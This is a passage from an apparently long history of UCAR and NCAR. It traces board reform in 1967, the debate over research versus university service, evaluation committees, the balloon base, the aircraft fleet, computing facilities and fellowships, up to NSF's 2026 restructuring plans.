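In January 1967 the trustees compared this plan with two others that would have let every university keep its own trustee. Either would have created a board of at least 23 that grew with each new member. After much debate the trustees chose the 15-person board. The original universities gave up 28 guaranteed seats, although nobody could have forced them to, and some of them were certain to have no trustee. Their agreement suggests that by then they considered an effective board more important than permanent representation.

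The old board kept control at first by choosing the new board itself. It did so at its last meeting, in May 1967, just before the first annual meeting of the members. The bylaws gave 11 of the 15 seats to the outgoing executive committee, and the old board filled the other four. Two of those four were university seats, which went to Ray Chamberlain of Colorado State and Walter Saucier of Oklahoma. Both universities had joined since 1964.

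The members elected trustees for the first time in October 1968, choosing four university trustees from eight candidates. The winners were Kassander, Chamberlain, Gilbert Lee of Chicago and Helmut Landsberg of Maryland, which had joined only a year earlier. Two of the four came from founding universities and two from newer members. This was only one election, but it is reasonable evidence that the reform had given the newer members real influence.

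### Separating the president from the director

Roberts had been running both UCAR and NCAR with the title of director. The January 1967 bylaws also made UCAR's chief executive its president, to comply with a new Colorado law on nonprofit corporations, so Roberts now had two titles. (UCAR's own dates for his presidency, 1960 to 1973, include the years before the title existed.)

That July he suggested that different people should serve as president and director. The president would carry out the board's policies and administer the whole corporation. The director would plan and direct NCAR's work and answer to the president. When the members discussed the idea in October, someone proposed giving Roberts a deputy at NCAR instead. Roberts replied that he could not provide the scientific leadership NCAR needed while doing both jobs, and that a deputy would lack the authority and prestige to provide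 it for him. The members changed the bylaws to allow the separation.

John Firor, the head of the High Altitude Observatory, became acting director that fall. Houghton led a committee to advise Roberts on a permanent director. The committee listed acceptable candidates but could not agree unanimously on any, and concluded that Roberts, as president, should decide. Roberts picked Firor, who was on the list. The board appointed him in May 1968, and NSF approved the appointment later that month.

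In 1960 the trustees had found, interviewed and negotiated with the candidates for director, whereas in 1968 they confirmed the president's choice of director. The universities now elected a board, which supervised a president, who supervised the director. This arrangement was more workable for a large membership, but it gave each university less direct control over the laboratory than the 1958 bylaws had.

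### The structure today

According to UCAR's *Member Institutions*, the 129 current members come from across North America. The consortium began admitting Canadian universities in 1970, when Toronto joined as an international member that could take part in discussions but not vote. Membership has fallen slightly since 2024. Dammann (2024), in *UCAR welcomes five new university members!*, counted 131 members after the October 2024 annual meeting. The University of Florida joined a year later, according to NCAR & UCAR News' *UCAR members elect two new trustees*, so at least three members must have left since the 2024 count.

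UCAR's current system still resembles the 1967 one. Each university can send two representatives to a meeting every October to vote on bylaws, memberships, trustees and committees, according to UCAR's *Annual Members Meetings*. A membership committee first reviews an applicant's documents and visits its campus. Existing members also have to renew, and each renewal requires a vote.

A nominating committee, which the representatives elect from among themselves, proposes candidates for the board. For 2027, UCAR listed four openings for university trustees, the same number that members elected each year under the 1967 rules. It also listed four openings for trustees-at-large, more than the total number of trustees-at-large on the 1967 board. If each university still had two trustees, as under the original rule, the board would now have at least 258 members.

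## Research institute or service for universities?

By 1967 the universities had settled how to choose the people who ran NCAR, but they still disagreed about its main purpose. Some scientists wanted a research institute whose permanent staff would produce major results and so raise the standard of the whole field. Others wanted a service that would supply universities with the aircraft, balloons, computers and expert help they could not afford.

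Hardly anyone wanted only an institute or only a service. People who favored an institute still expected professors to use its equipment, and people who favored a service expected it to employ good scientists. They disagreed about whose project should get an aircraft when it was free for only one, and whether to hire a theorist or a radar engineer when the budget wouldn't cover both. They also disagreed about whether a center helps universities more by doing outstanding research that professors can join or by giving professors what they ask for.

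### What the founding documents supported

The resolution of the New York conference in January 1958 called for an institute that would bring scientists together and provide large research facilities, without ranking these aims. At Madison that March, according to Hallgren, the University Committee generally agreed that the institute should stimulate a rapid expansion of research, tackle problems too large for universities and provide a pool of meteorologists, but it did not rank its aims either.

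Supporters of an institute could cite the University Committee's first reason for having one: to study the atmosphere's fundamental problems on a scale that matched them. They could also cite the March 1960 talks, where UCAR's negotiators and Walter Orr Roberts agreed on a strong central laboratory. Roberts told the American Meteorological Society in 1987 that NCAR was meant to be an intellectual center rather than a facility. He said his main task had been to attract first-rate people, and that the building and equipment were secondary.

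Harriet Crowe, who started as Roberts's secretary in 1960 and became a UCAR vice president, found another argument in the early minutes. She explained in UCAR's *Interview with Harriet B. Crowe* (1990) that universities appointed people by department and judged them by the standards of their own discipline, so the founders thought a place like NCAR was much better suited to work that combined disciplines.

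Those who wanted the center to be a service for universities could cite the agreement the universities drafted in July 1958. It gave their corporation five purposes, only one of which was to run an institute. The others included fostering research at the universities and assisting institutions and individuals. The University Committee had also written that the institute should organize its activities to strengthen university programs, and that most of its scientists should be temporary. And in 1959 the National Science Board had approved only a small staff to plan research and manage facilities.

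The founders also worried that scientists at NCAR and at universities would compete for the same talent and federal money. According to Physics Today, the solution was to make the universities NCAR's "primary customer" and have NCAR do what they would struggle to do alone.

Each side was right about a different group of founders. By 1960 UCAR's trustees clearly wanted a research institute, while the Board had approved something much closer to a service for universities.

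### The Ten-Year Plan

NCAR's senior staff began writing a long-term plan in the spring of 1961 and issued it that November. They gave NCAR five goals:

1. Study the fundamental problems of the atmospheric sciences, across disciplines and on a scale that matched their global importance.
2. Provide facilities for the whole scientific community, or arrange for others to provide them, where the cost was beyond a single university or research group.
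3. Sponsor and assist the planning of research and facilities on a national scale.
4. Give more scientists the chance to do postdoctoral work, through short-term appointments at NCAR.
5. Take part in international cooperation and encourage new forms of it.

NCAR's own research was the first of its five listed goals, but the other four were largely about helping people outside NCAR. Hallgren mentions no division of money or staff among the five.

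The staff assessed how likely scientists were to reach various research goals within certain periods. They also described NCAR's four planned areas of work: the motion of the air, its physics and chemistry, its interaction with land and sea, and its interaction with the sun and space. They wrote less about equipment. A balloon facility was under way, but they said they needed to know more about researchers' needs before they could plan other national facilities effectively. This gave the research institute a head start, because scientists could begin work while planners were still surveying demand for most of the services.

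### Three divisions

In 1962 the staff proposed dividing NCAR into three parallel parts, each under an associate director:

- The Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences would study the weather and the air. Philip Thompson, whom Roberts had recruited from the Air Force, was its head.
- The High Altitude Observatory would continue to study the sun and the upper atmosphere under John Firor.
- Facilities and Administration, under Daniel Rex, would run the shared equipment and the business side.

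The trustees approved the plan in October. The following year, a committee of trustees approved making Facilities a division of its own, which gave the people who served outside users the same formal rank as those who did research.

Facilities was to develop equipment for NCAR's own scientists as well as national facilities for everyone. In March 1964 UCAR began calling the national facilities "joint-use" facilities, which was more accurate because NCAR's staff also wanted to use them.

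The Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences had 14 research programs by the end of 1962, although it had reached only 40% of its planned strength. Most of the effort went into atmospheric chemistry and physical meteorology. NCAR did not consider this a serious imbalance, because the programs followed the interests of the scientists it had hired. That freedom probably helped with recruiting, but the resulting programs looked more like a large university department than a coordinated study of the global atmosphere.

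### The 1966 appraisal

In October 1964 UCAR's new Council of Members appointed a committee to evaluate NCAR's research and examine its goals. All six members were scientists from UCAR universities, and two had helped plan the institute. Henry Booker of Cornell had served on the Academy committee. Robert Fleagle of Washington, the acting chairman, had been an alternate in the University Committee's working group on the institute.

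The Evaluation and Goals Committee, as it became known, first proposed to judge NCAR's scientists much as NSF judged professors:

1. Each year the director would give the committee a list of NCAR's research.
2. The committee would choose a third of the programs, and their scientists would write full proposals justifying the work.
3. NSF would send the proposals to anonymous reviewers.
4. The committee would combine the reviews with its own reading of NCAR's publications and its talks with the staff, and report to the council.

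The council approved this in March 1965. It was a reasonable response, since professors had to compete for grants while NCAR's scientists worked from the center's annual budget.

In the appraisal it presented a year later, the committee wrote that NCAR's central objective should be "major research achievements on the crucial scientific problems" of the atmosphere. It held that the primary responsibility of Facilities was to support NCAR's own scientists in that work, and that plans for new facilities should give special emphasis to group projects that served the center's main research goals. Under these priorities, a professor with an unrelated project could still have asked for an aircraft, but would presumably have had to wait behind NCAR's staff.

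The recommendation is surprising because it came from university scientists. They were not hostile to outside users, and only three months earlier the committee had approved turning NCAR's field observing equipment into a joint-use facility. Roberts and several councilors objected that the appraisal changed NCAR's original emphasis, if not its policy. They said NCAR was supposed to improve atmospheric research as a whole and respond to universities' needs, rather than concentrate on its own research objectives.

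The committee answered that NCAR would help universities most efficiently by setting high standards and running joint programs with university scientists. It also complained that NCAR had been slow to develop programs that no single university could run alone.

That complaint was the committee's best argument. If NCAR mostly did work that a good department could do, UCAR could not answer the Board's old question of why the money should not go to the departments. But the timing of the appraisal was a little unfair, because NCAR did not install its first very large computer until May 1966, two months later, and the staff did not start moving into the mesa laboratory until that fall.

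Some large projects had also begun. Akira Kasahara and Warren Washington had been developing a computer model of global air circulation since 1964. In the month of the appraisal, NCAR and its partners began test-flying balloons in New Zealand that were designed to drift with the wind at a constant level for months. These were the kinds of project the founders had wanted, but they had come late and had not yet produced much.

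The committee wanted NCAR to put research before services and to concentrate that research on a few crucial problems under strong scientific leaders. Roberts could have accepted the second change without the first.

Roberts's position in 1966 is hard to reconcile with his 1987 interview, in which he said NCAR's goal was "first and foremost" to be a place for good science. He may have meant that the best people should be free to follow their own ideas, which is different from giving a central program first claim on the equipment. Or he may have remembered the plans of 1960 better than the argument of 1966. Hallgren's account is better evidence of what he argued in 1966, because she worked mainly from UCAR's records.

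The committee also wanted a deliberate and continuing turnover of a substantial part of the research staff, and suggested that NCAR consider a system of ranks. Both sides had reasons to like turnover, which would make room for better scientists and send experienced people back to the universities. But too much turnover would have broken up the teams that large problems required.

The council accepted the appraisal and sent it to the trustees, who in April 1966 distributed its sections among their committees and NCAR's staff. Hallgren reports no vote on which purpose came first. But in 1967 NCAR moved toward the more concentrated research the committee had wanted, when the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences formed two departments to help it develop major joint objectives. Thompson's department focused on the global circulation and the rising air currents that build clouds, and Richard Cadle's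 on how rain forms and how the air carries trace substances over long distances.

### Pressure for useful results

Meanwhile NSF and Congress wanted research with practical benefits, which neither side had made central to its case. Roberts recalled that Leland Haworth, who became NSF's director in 1963, pushed strongly for such research. Roberts himself thought the senior scientists should together spend about half their effort on whatever they found most important and half on large problems whose solution would clearly benefit society. He remembered a colleague, Patrick Squires, saying more bluntly, "be awfully good or be awfully relevant".

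In April 1965 the trustees authorized Roberts to appoint an associate director for applied work. The subjects planned for a new division included air pollution and deliberate or accidental changes to the climate. The Evaluation and Goals Committee liked the aim but preferred temporary projects within the existing organization. NCAR ended up with a small applications program inside Facilities, and the program closed in 1969.

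That September NSF asked NCAR to manage the National Hail Research Experiment, a five-year project to find out how severe storms produce hail and, if possible, how to prevent it. NCAR would coordinate groups from six other institutions, including the universities of Chicago and Wyoming. The work was useful and too large for one department, so it addressed the committee's main complaint. Individual scientists found it less attractive. Ed Wolff, a longtime member of Roberts's staff, recalled Chester Newton remarking that if he had two lives he would give one of them to the hail project.

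### The reviews of 1968 and 1969

The members' meeting kept the Evaluation and Goals Committee after the reorganization of 1967. Ralph Bolgiano of Cornell chaired it for the 1968 review, which examined a third of each division. The committee again wanted NCAR to put science ahead of services. NCAR was helping to prepare the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international plan to observe the whole atmosphere, and the committee said it should emphasize its scientific abilities rather than its logistics. It also thought that:

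- every group at NCAR should pay more attention to the atmosphere as a whole
- some programs should bring in synoptic meteorologists, who study weather patterns over large areas
- Facilities should develop measuring systems only when scientists requested them
- NCAR and UCAR should immediately consider restructuring the High Altitude Observatory, both internally and in its relation to the rest of the center.

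In 1969 the committee reviewed Facilities as a whole and judged its operations and logistics excellent. But it found the long-range planning weak, and thought the division put too little emphasis on research and development and didn't use its advisory panels effectively. Outside experts sat on these panels, so neglecting them was a failure in NCAR's service to other scientists as well as in its management. The advice in the two reviews conflicted somewhat, since a division that develops instruments only on request will find it harder to plan years ahead.

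Roberts, by then UCAR's president, proposed a second Blue Book in May 1969, nine years after the first contract. It would set out NCAR's aims for the next decade, including the proper mission of Facilities and NCAR's part in education and applied research. The members asked the Evaluation and Goals Committee to help with the long-range plan.

### The Joint Evaluation Committee

UCAR and NSF jointly convened a committee for the next review in the early 1970s because of concerns about how NCAR was managed. Crowe remembered the committee asking whether the center was going in the right direction, whether its work and staff were good enough by university standards, and whether it still met the universities' needs, questions that reflected both views of NCAR's purpose. Earl Droessler, who interviewed Crowe and had been a trustee in the late 1960s, recalled that the committee began with the quality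 and quantity of NCAR's science and then turned to the management of NCAR and UCAR.

The committee reported in November 1972. It "severely criticized many aspects of NCAR's attitudes, management and organization" and demanded an immediate response, according to the NCAR Archives' *Joint Evaluation Committee (JEC), 1970-1974*. UCAR's trustees took the report seriously. The NCAR Archives hold their reply to NSF and the member universities, dated May 12, 1973, a separate review of the High Altitude Observatory from that October, and a final report from January 1974.

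Crowe and Droessler both said that the evaluation led to Roberts's resignation as president. The official announcement in October 1973 was more discreet. UCAR (1973) said Roberts had announced several months earlier that he planned to retire from his administrative duties within a year, and quoted him as looking forward to more time for international cooperation and his own research. Crowe and Droessler were speaking 17 years later, but both had inside knowledge of UCAR, and the dates fit their account. Roberts may well have wanted the extra time too.

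Around this time Roberts proposed that UCAR set up a committee on education. Crowe thought this farsighted, but recalled that others saw it as a distraction from running NCAR and an intrusion on teaching, which was the universities' own work.

The trustees replaced Roberts with Francis Bretherton, a 38-year-old professor at Johns Hopkins who studied the motion of the atmosphere and oceans. Thomas Malone, who now chaired the board, called him one of the most productive scientists in the field. Bretherton had taken office by early December 1973. According to Droessler, he also became director of NCAR, which reversed the separation of the two jobs that Roberts had proposed in 1967. The biographical entry *Firor, John (William)* lists Firor as NCAR's director until 1974 and its executive director from then until 1980.

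### How the balance settled

The evaluation was traumatic for the staff. Crowe recalled that every employee, from file clerks to scientists, received an individual performance review. NCAR then adopted stricter rules for scientific appointments, enforced them more firmly, and reorganized its divisions. Bretherton's task was to bring order to the research program. These changes included much of what the 1966 committee had wanted, particularly higher standards and stronger scientific leadership.

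Yet Crowe did not think NCAR's basic direction had changed. It remained a research laboratory that also ran equipment for others, and the main change was a temporary retreat from Roberts's newer ideas. She had a stake in the institution's reputation, but her frankness about the upheaval makes her judgment more believable.

The balance continued to depend on who was president. In Crowe's account, Bretherton concentrated on the quality of NCAR's science, and his successor, Robert White, focused on Washington. The next two presidents, Clifford Murino and Richard Anthes, paid much closer attention to the universities. From about the mid-1970s, UCAR also had a university relations committee of at least 12 people, usually younger faculty members. The committee couldn't give orders, but it met twice a year to question UCAR's managers about anything that bothered its members or their colleagues.

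UCAR also found a way to serve universities without relying on NCAR for everything. Bretherton suggested that UCAR manage projects for the universities, with NCAR taking part on the same footing as any one university. White developed the idea. By 1990 UCAR was running programs worth about $80 million a year, of which NCAR accounted for $50 million to $60 million. One of the other programs trained weather forecasters to use new techniques. The arrangement relieved some of the pressure on NCAR, but it did not settle who should have priority in using NCAR's own staff and equipment.

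Some of NCAR's best work served both purposes. In 1987 Roberts ranked large computer models of weather and climate among its most significant achievements. One was the community climate model, which NCAR developed and scientists elsewhere could adapt for their own experiments. The model would have been hard to build without a research staff, and NCAR would have had little reason to make it easy for others to use if it had worked only for itself.

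### The present agreement

NCAR's defenders still describe it both as a research institute and as a service for universities. Physics Today emphasizes its role in serving universities, while AEI's *Shutting Down NCAR Is Vindictive Governance* says it was founded to do research on a larger scale than any single university could.

NCAR now operates under a cooperative agreement between NSF and UCAR. NSF renewed it in 2023, and it runs through 2028, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Submits Comments Imploring Preservation of National Center for Atmospheric Research*. The Union, an advocacy group that opposes breaking up the center, announced in *Amid Federal Moves to Dismantle Premier Atmospheric Research Center* (2026) that it had asked NSF on March 2, 2026 to release the agreement to the public. Outsiders were therefore apparently debating NCAR's future without access to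 the terms that define its duties. In January, NSF had invited proposals for restructuring the center, which could leave different organizations doing the research and running the equipment.

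## Balloons, aircraft and computers for common use

Both sides in the argument over NCAR's purpose expected it to lend equipment to outside scientists. During the 1960s, while setting up a balloon base, a small fleet of aircraft and a computing center, NCAR's staff and trustees worked out which equipment was worth buying, whose project would get it first, and who would pay for the fuel and helium.

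### The procedure for a new facility

In 1963, when Facilities became a separate division, NCAR adopted a standard way of starting what it later called a joint-use facility. Hallgren describes three steps:

1. A survey group of specialists from outside NCAR studied what the country's scientists needed and could not get. It also advised on what part, if any, NCAR should play in providing it.
2. UCAR's executive committee decided whether to go ahead.
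3. Once the facility existed, a panel of outside scientists advised its managers on scientific questions and policy, including how to judge requests from people who did not work at NCAR.

The survey gave the trustees an opinion from people who would not be running the equipment. But the opinion was not disinterested, since specialists usually want more of their own technique. Three of the eight people who surveyed the need for aircraft later sat on the seven-member aircraft panel.

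Not every survey led to a facility. In the fall of 1963, seven specialists led by Hans Panofsky of Pennsylvania State University began surveying equipment for measuring weather on small and medium scales. In March 1964 they recommended a national facility but did not specify what NCAR should do about it.

The procedure was also a way to ration equipment. In the fall of 1964 NCAR assembled a pool of radar and measuring devices for scientists working in the field, and several universities borrowed from it informally. Within a year nearly everything was in use. The staff then asked to make the pool a joint-use facility, mainly because the other facilities had a regular way of setting priorities and this one did not. The executive committee agreed in January 1966.

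Of the three large facilities, only the aircraft went through all the steps of the procedure in order. Planning for the balloons began before the procedure existed, and the computer never had a survey group.

### The balloon base

A large plastic balloon can carry a telescope or an air sampler to 100,000 feet, above almost all the atmosphere, and keep it there for hours. In the late 1950s the Navy, the Air Force and four companies were flying such balloons in the United States, and about half of them worked. According to the ballooning website StratoCat, whose history draws on information from UCAR, none of these groups focused on helping scientists who wanted to use the balloons.

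Walter Orr Roberts called a conference of balloon users in December 1960 and took a plan to the executive committee a month later. NCAR would employ engineers to advise scientists, and a private company would run the launches under NCAR's supervision. Vincent Lally, who was to lead the engineers, had joined by June 1961. A panel of users met for the first time in October and elected Verner Suomi of Wisconsin chairman.

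Choosing a site took until the following spring. The staff first considered surface winds, cloud cover and where the instruments would land, since a crew had to be able to follow and recover them after a flight of about half a day. This narrowed the search to eastern Texas and the neighboring corners of Arkansas and Louisiana. Within that area, the staff wanted a place far from the main air routes but close to an airfield and a fair-sized town, with cooperative officials.

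NCAR's first choice for a balloon launching station was Hope, Arkansas, where the Princeton astronomer Martin Schwarzschild had already made a test flight for a balloon-borne telescope. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected the site because too many planes flew nearby. NCAR chose Palestine, Texas, in March 1962. Physics Today's *Balloons* (1962) repeated the official claim that no existing launching station offered a better combination of climate and flight paths for recovering instruments year-round. This claim was better supported than the similar one for Boulder, because this time the staff had compared sites across a whole region and an outside agency had overruled their first choice.

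The first balloon went up from Palestine on December 12, 1962, to test the launch system for Schwarzschild's telescope. Full-scale operations began in August 1963. In its first full year the base launched 83 flights, 68 of them for science and 15 to test or develop balloons. According to StratoCat, 71% of the scientific flights succeeded, so about 20 failed.

### The quarrel with the contractors

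Raven Industries, which also made balloons, was the first company to operate the base. In 1964 NSF decided to require competitive bids for the operating contract every year. NCAR's staff thought a company that might lose the job every twelve months could never build an experienced crew, so they decided that NCAR should do the work itself, and the balloon panel approved.

The private balloon contractors objected strongly. Hallgren does not give their reasons, but some of the companies had been flying balloons before NCAR existed, and a government-funded laboratory was proposing to take over their business. By the summer of 1965 the two sides had compromised on bidding every two years. Winzen Research of Minneapolis won the first contract that fall.

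The compromise lasted for one contract, which ended in October 1967. NCAR's staff then took over the base and kept Winzen only to supply two light planes, their pilots and a hangar. The success rate of scientific flights rose from 68% to 84% between 1965 and 1970. This fits the staff's argument for a permanent crew, but engineers were also introducing better balloon materials, electronics and launch equipment in those years, and nobody has separated the effects.

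A later change of contractor suggests that the staff's fear was somewhat exaggerated, though a change every year would have been harder on everyone. In 1987 UCAR had to bid to run the base and lost to New Mexico State University. The university hired all of the existing operations staff and moved only three of its own people to Texas. A launch crew left for Australia a few weeks later, as planned.

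By then NASA had replaced NSF as the base's sponsor. The change came in 1982 according to NASA and in 1983 according to StratoCat. Many of the base's users had always been astronomers and physicists rather than meteorologists. In March 1964, for example, NCAR's High Altitude Observatory used a balloon to take 118 photographs of the sun's corona from 100,000 feet. The committee that appraised NCAR in 1966 wanted NSF's physics section to share the cost of the base with its atmospheric section.

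The base still belongs to NASA's balloon program. According to NASA, it was renamed the Columbia Scientific Balloon Facility in 2006, in memory of the crew of the space shuttle *Columbia*. NCAR is now one of its customers. Peraton's *How a small NASA facility in East Texas builds the largest balloons* describes a team leaving Boulder for Palestine in November.

### A ruling against leased aircraft

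NCAR approached aircraft more cautiously. In the fall of 1962 it worked with the US Weather Bureau on a preliminary survey of what researchers needed. The formal survey group first met in July 1963 and elected as chairman Robert Ragotzkie, who was later on the aircraft panel. Its members set out to determine which needs nobody could then meet, which of those mattered most, and how best to meet them.

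They recommended in early 1964 that NCAR set up a national aircraft facility. NCAR was to advise scientists, train them in observing from the air and start acquiring planes at once. It would fly for its own staff first and use the experience to build a service that could meet a significant part of the universities' needs. The executive committee approved this in March.

The staff arranged to lease a Beech Queen Air 80, a twin-engine plane, from Combs Aircraft, which had fitted it with special antennas, amplifiers and recorders. Buying a plane would have meant waiting for the next budget, because Congress had to authorize the purchase specifically in an appropriations law. In May the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending for Congress, ruled that the restriction on buying aircraft with NSF contract money also applied to leasing them. The ruling surprised both NSF and NCAR. NSF had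 to reject the Queen Air lease, and it asked NCAR to cancel the planes that tracked balloons from Palestine. The balloons could not fly safely without those planes, so complying would have closed the balloon base.

UCAR had a little money of its own because NSF paid it a fee for managing NCAR, separate from the money for running the laboratory. In 1962 Paul Scherer of NSF suggested setting aside some of the fee as "venture money" for imaginative spending that could not wait. The executive committee did so in January 1963, creating the Venture Fund and allowing the director to spend up to $20,000 on activities outside NCAR's normal programs. The fund's first commitment was to help bring a distinguished visiting scholar to NCAR.

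Roberts now committed $28,587 from the fund to lease the Queen Air for four months, with the agreement of UCAR's chairman, Horace Byers. In July the executive committee approved his decision, arranged to restore the fund to $40,000 each year, and told him to take all reasonable steps to support the balloon base.

The same problem came back the next season. By then Congress had allowed NCAR to lease two aircraft, but the staff expected to keep two Queen Airs fully occupied and still needed a plane to track the balloons. In January 1965 the executive committee agreed to pay for the third plane out of UCAR's unallocated funds. These amounts were tiny for a laboratory with a budget of several million dollars, but the restriction applied to federal money, so they had to come from UCAR's small private reserve.

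### The fleet and the loss of a Queen Air

NCAR added a third Queen Air in 1966, after a shortage of money ended its plan to get a jet that summer. It got the jet, a North American Sabreliner, two years later. NCAR had contracted to acquire the Sabreliner and a Beechcraft 99 by lease-purchase, but the House of Representatives removed the authorization. The Senate approved buying both planes outright because that would cost the government less in the end, and the Senate's version survived. In April 1968 NSF also obtained a surplus DeHavilland Buffalo from NASA, and the Buffalo replaced the Beechcraft in NCAR's plans. The plane was free, but it was too tall for any hangar at the local airport, so NSF had to pay for a new hangar.

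Scientists from several institutions used the planes together. In 1968 and 1969 NCAR flew them in two experiments near Barbados that studied how the air and the tropical ocean affect each other. Florida State University led the first experiment, and a federal agency led the second.

On October 23, 1968, the same month the Sabreliner arrived, one of the Queen Airs disappeared over Lake Superior during a routine research flight for the University of Wisconsin. Three men died: Robert Carew, an NCAR pilot; Gordon Jones, a copilot from Combs Aircraft; and V. Krishna Menon, a scientific observer from the university. As far as investigators could tell, the plane was in good order and the crew had followed proper procedures. Searchers spent the summer of 1969 looking for wreckage on the lake bottom and found none. The trustees agreed that further searching was not feasible, and the cause remains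 unknown. They had authorized a replacement plane that January, and it was flying by the summer.

The fleet never came close to the nine planes in the 1959 plan, and it is even smaller today. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter*, which invited proposals for restructuring NCAR in 2026, names two research aircraft, a Gulfstream V jet and an EC-130, and NSF was considering transferring or disposing of both. NSF owns the planes and NCAR operates them. NCAR offers university researchers aircraft, portable ground instruments and help interpreting the measurements. The Gulfstream recently had the full inspection it needs every six years. NCAR moved its recurring inspections to the winter to avoid interrupting summer research flights.

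### Paying for helium

Scientists from outside NCAR had to pay for the supplies they used, and they spent most of that money on balloons and helium. NCAR would buy a balloon, and the scientist would fly it and then repay NCAR from a grant.

By 1965 NSF had concluded that a federal statute required NCAR to send these payments to the US Treasury rather than keep them. If NCAR spent $10,000 of its NSF money on a balloon and a university paid it back, the $10,000 would go to the Treasury, and NCAR would have $10,000 less for its own work. The more flights it arranged for others, the more money it would lose. NSF also determined that the payments had to come out of NCAR's allocation for fiscal year 1966, which was $10.32 million.

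NCAR's first response was to stop buying supplies for users. Instead, it put scientists in touch with balloon makers and acted as an agent for the company that sold the helium. This avoided the loss but was less efficient, and it wasted the expertise of the people at the base, who knew far more about buying balloons than most of their customers did.

NSF promised to ask Congress to change the law. Meanwhile, in January 1966, UCAR set up a Revolving Fund of $100,000, separate from the Venture Fund:

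1. UCAR used the fund to buy the balloon.
2. The scientist repaid UCAR the actual cost, plus incidental expenses and interest.
3. The payment went back into the fund, which could then buy another balloon.

The advance now came from UCAR rather than from NCAR's federal budget, so UCAR could keep the repayment. The solution depended on UCAR, as NCAR's managing company, having $100,000 to spare. It would have had great difficulty finding that much when NCAR began.

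### A computer too expensive to keep to itself

NCAR acquired its first computer, a small IBM 1620, in April 1961. For larger calculations, it might be able to share its Boulder neighbors' machines, such as one the National Bureau of Standards planned to install in late 1962. But the staff had already decided that by 1965 they would need a faster computer than any then on the market.

Three specialists advised them on which computer to get: Thornton Fry, a consultant to Roberts; Aksel Wiin-Nielsen of NCAR; and Sidney Fernbach of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California. In April 1962 they recommended the Control Data 6600, a new design that used standard components. They expected it to be five times as fast as IBM's Stretch at two-thirds of the cost, and ten times as fast as Remington Rand's LARC at about the same price. NCAR would get the second or third one made. The machine would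 cost $6.75 million, and Control Data would probably want a firm order rather than a lease.

Congress gave NCAR only $5 million for all its work in fiscal year 1963, and NSF repeatedly deleted the computer from the center's budget requests. In early fall 1963 the question of the computer reached a subcommittee of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the White House. The subcommittee, chaired by the statistician John Tukey, concluded that NCAR did not yet have enough expertise in computing or in research that relied heavily on it. NCAR could therefore justify the machine only if outside scientists used it too.

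The panel was right about the state of NCAR's research, since work on its global circulation model did not begin until 1964. But the reasoning was a little circular, because modelers had little reason to join a laboratory without a computer that could run their models. Requiring NCAR to share the computer was a sensible solution, since others could use the computer time if NCAR's own modelers were slow to arrive.

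The staff leased a smaller Control Data 3600, installed it in November 1963, and began creating a joint-use computing facility. The executive committee authorized the facility in March 1964. Fry had studied the possibility of a national facility as early as 1961, but NCAR had planned the computer mainly for its own scientists. It opened the machine to universities at least partly because it could not otherwise get the money. The work on aircraft, by contrast, had begun with a survey of outside scientists.

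The facility got an outside panel that spring, under Cecil Leith of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory. One member, Wiin-Nielsen, was reviewing a purchase he had himself recommended before leaving for the University of Michigan.

Control Data solved much of the remaining problem by announcing a sharp cut in its rental charges from July 1964. Roberts quickly signed a conditional contract to lease a 6600, and UCAR's board approved the lease in October. Control Data also agreed to let NCAR use the machine free of charge beyond one working shift. The computer was due in the summer of 1965, but NCAR did not finish installing it until May 1966.

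Early in 1967 the company withdrew its educational discount. The staff calculated that buying the computer would now be cheaper than renting it for another five years, and on May 1 NCAR bought it for $2,671,880.50. NSF provided new money for all but about $207,000 of this. The price was 40% of the 1962 figure, but NCAR had also paid rent, and its scientists had used slower machines for several years.

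The computer was awkward to use from a distance in the early years. According to UCAR, people punched their programs into decks of cards and delivered them to the computer room by hand, which was much easier for someone who worked down the hall than for a professor in Florida. This may have given NCAR staff an advantage that rules about priorities could not remove.

### Computer time in 2026

NCAR's main computer is now Derecho, which began operating in 2023 in Cheyenne, Wyoming, at a supercomputing center that UCAR still manages under a June 2026 court order. According to ACCESS's *NSF NCAR's Derecho Expands Resources For Earth Science*, it can perform nearly 20 quadrillion calculations a second at peak. It has 2,488 ordinary computing units, each with 128 processor cores, and 82 units with graphics processors. More than 1,500 researchers use it each year.

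Nobody has to hand in cards any more, but they do have to apply for time, and the route depends on who they are:

- University researchers can apply for small amounts whenever they like. Reviewers consider large requests twice a year, as Unidata's *University Allocations of NSF NCAR HPC Resources Available* explains. NCAR's *University allocations* adds that the time is free and that NCAR favors projects too big for a researcher's own campus computers.
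- Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and new faculty can get time for work in earth science that has no outside funding. Other university researchers generally need an NSF award.
- Teachers can get time for their classes. NCAR's *University instructors* (2025) opened this to any two-year or four-year college in the country.
- The University of Wyoming has a reserved portion of the machine, which it allocates itself, as NCAR notes. The University of Wyoming's *Open Submission for NWSC Large Allocations* accepted proposals in any field that NSF supports, as well as subjects of strategic importance to the state.
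- NCAR's laboratories have their own allocations, and their scientists can compete for more.

NCAR (2026) offered up to 250 million core-hours in the staff competition that closed in October. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour. Derecho's CPU cores would supply about 2.8 billion core-hours a year if they ran continuously, so the competition could award about 9% of a year's capacity. The projects may run for several years, which would spread out the use, but the laboratories also have their regular allocations.

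The universities' share is harder to determine. YubaNet (2026), in a statement criticizing the plan to move the supercomputer to another operator, put its users at more than 4,000 researchers at 575 universities. That is many more than the annual figure for Derecho, perhaps because it covers a longer period or more than one machine. Neither figure measures the universities' share of computing time, since a single long climate simulation can use more time than hundreds of students. But if 575 is even roughly right, most of the universities that use the computer are not among UCAR's 129 members. The trustees of 1959 were right, at least about computing, that universities would not need to join.

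## Visitors, postdoctoral fellows and students

The planners of 1958 wanted people to move regularly between the institute and the universities. In the 1960s UCAR and NCAR started programs for graduate students, visiting professors and new PhDs, and another that sent NCAR scientists out to teach. The programs were small, and several soon ran short of money.

### Graduate fellowships

The fellowships came first. By October 1958 the planners had asked the Sloan Foundation for $45,000, enough for ten fellowships of $4,000 each and presumably the cost of running them. They sent 2,500 announcements in January 1959. Fifty-nine people applied, and the award committee, under Hans Neuberger of Pennsylvania State University, chose four in March.

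Hallgren does not explain why the committee filled fewer than half of the places. It may have made more awards later, or some of the winners may have gone elsewhere. But if the committee thought only four of the 59 were good enough, more fellowships would not have helped much.

The program lapsed and UCAR revived it in 1963, again without federal money. Hallgren records these contributions:

| Date | Source | Amount |
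|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Kettering Foundation | $20,000 |
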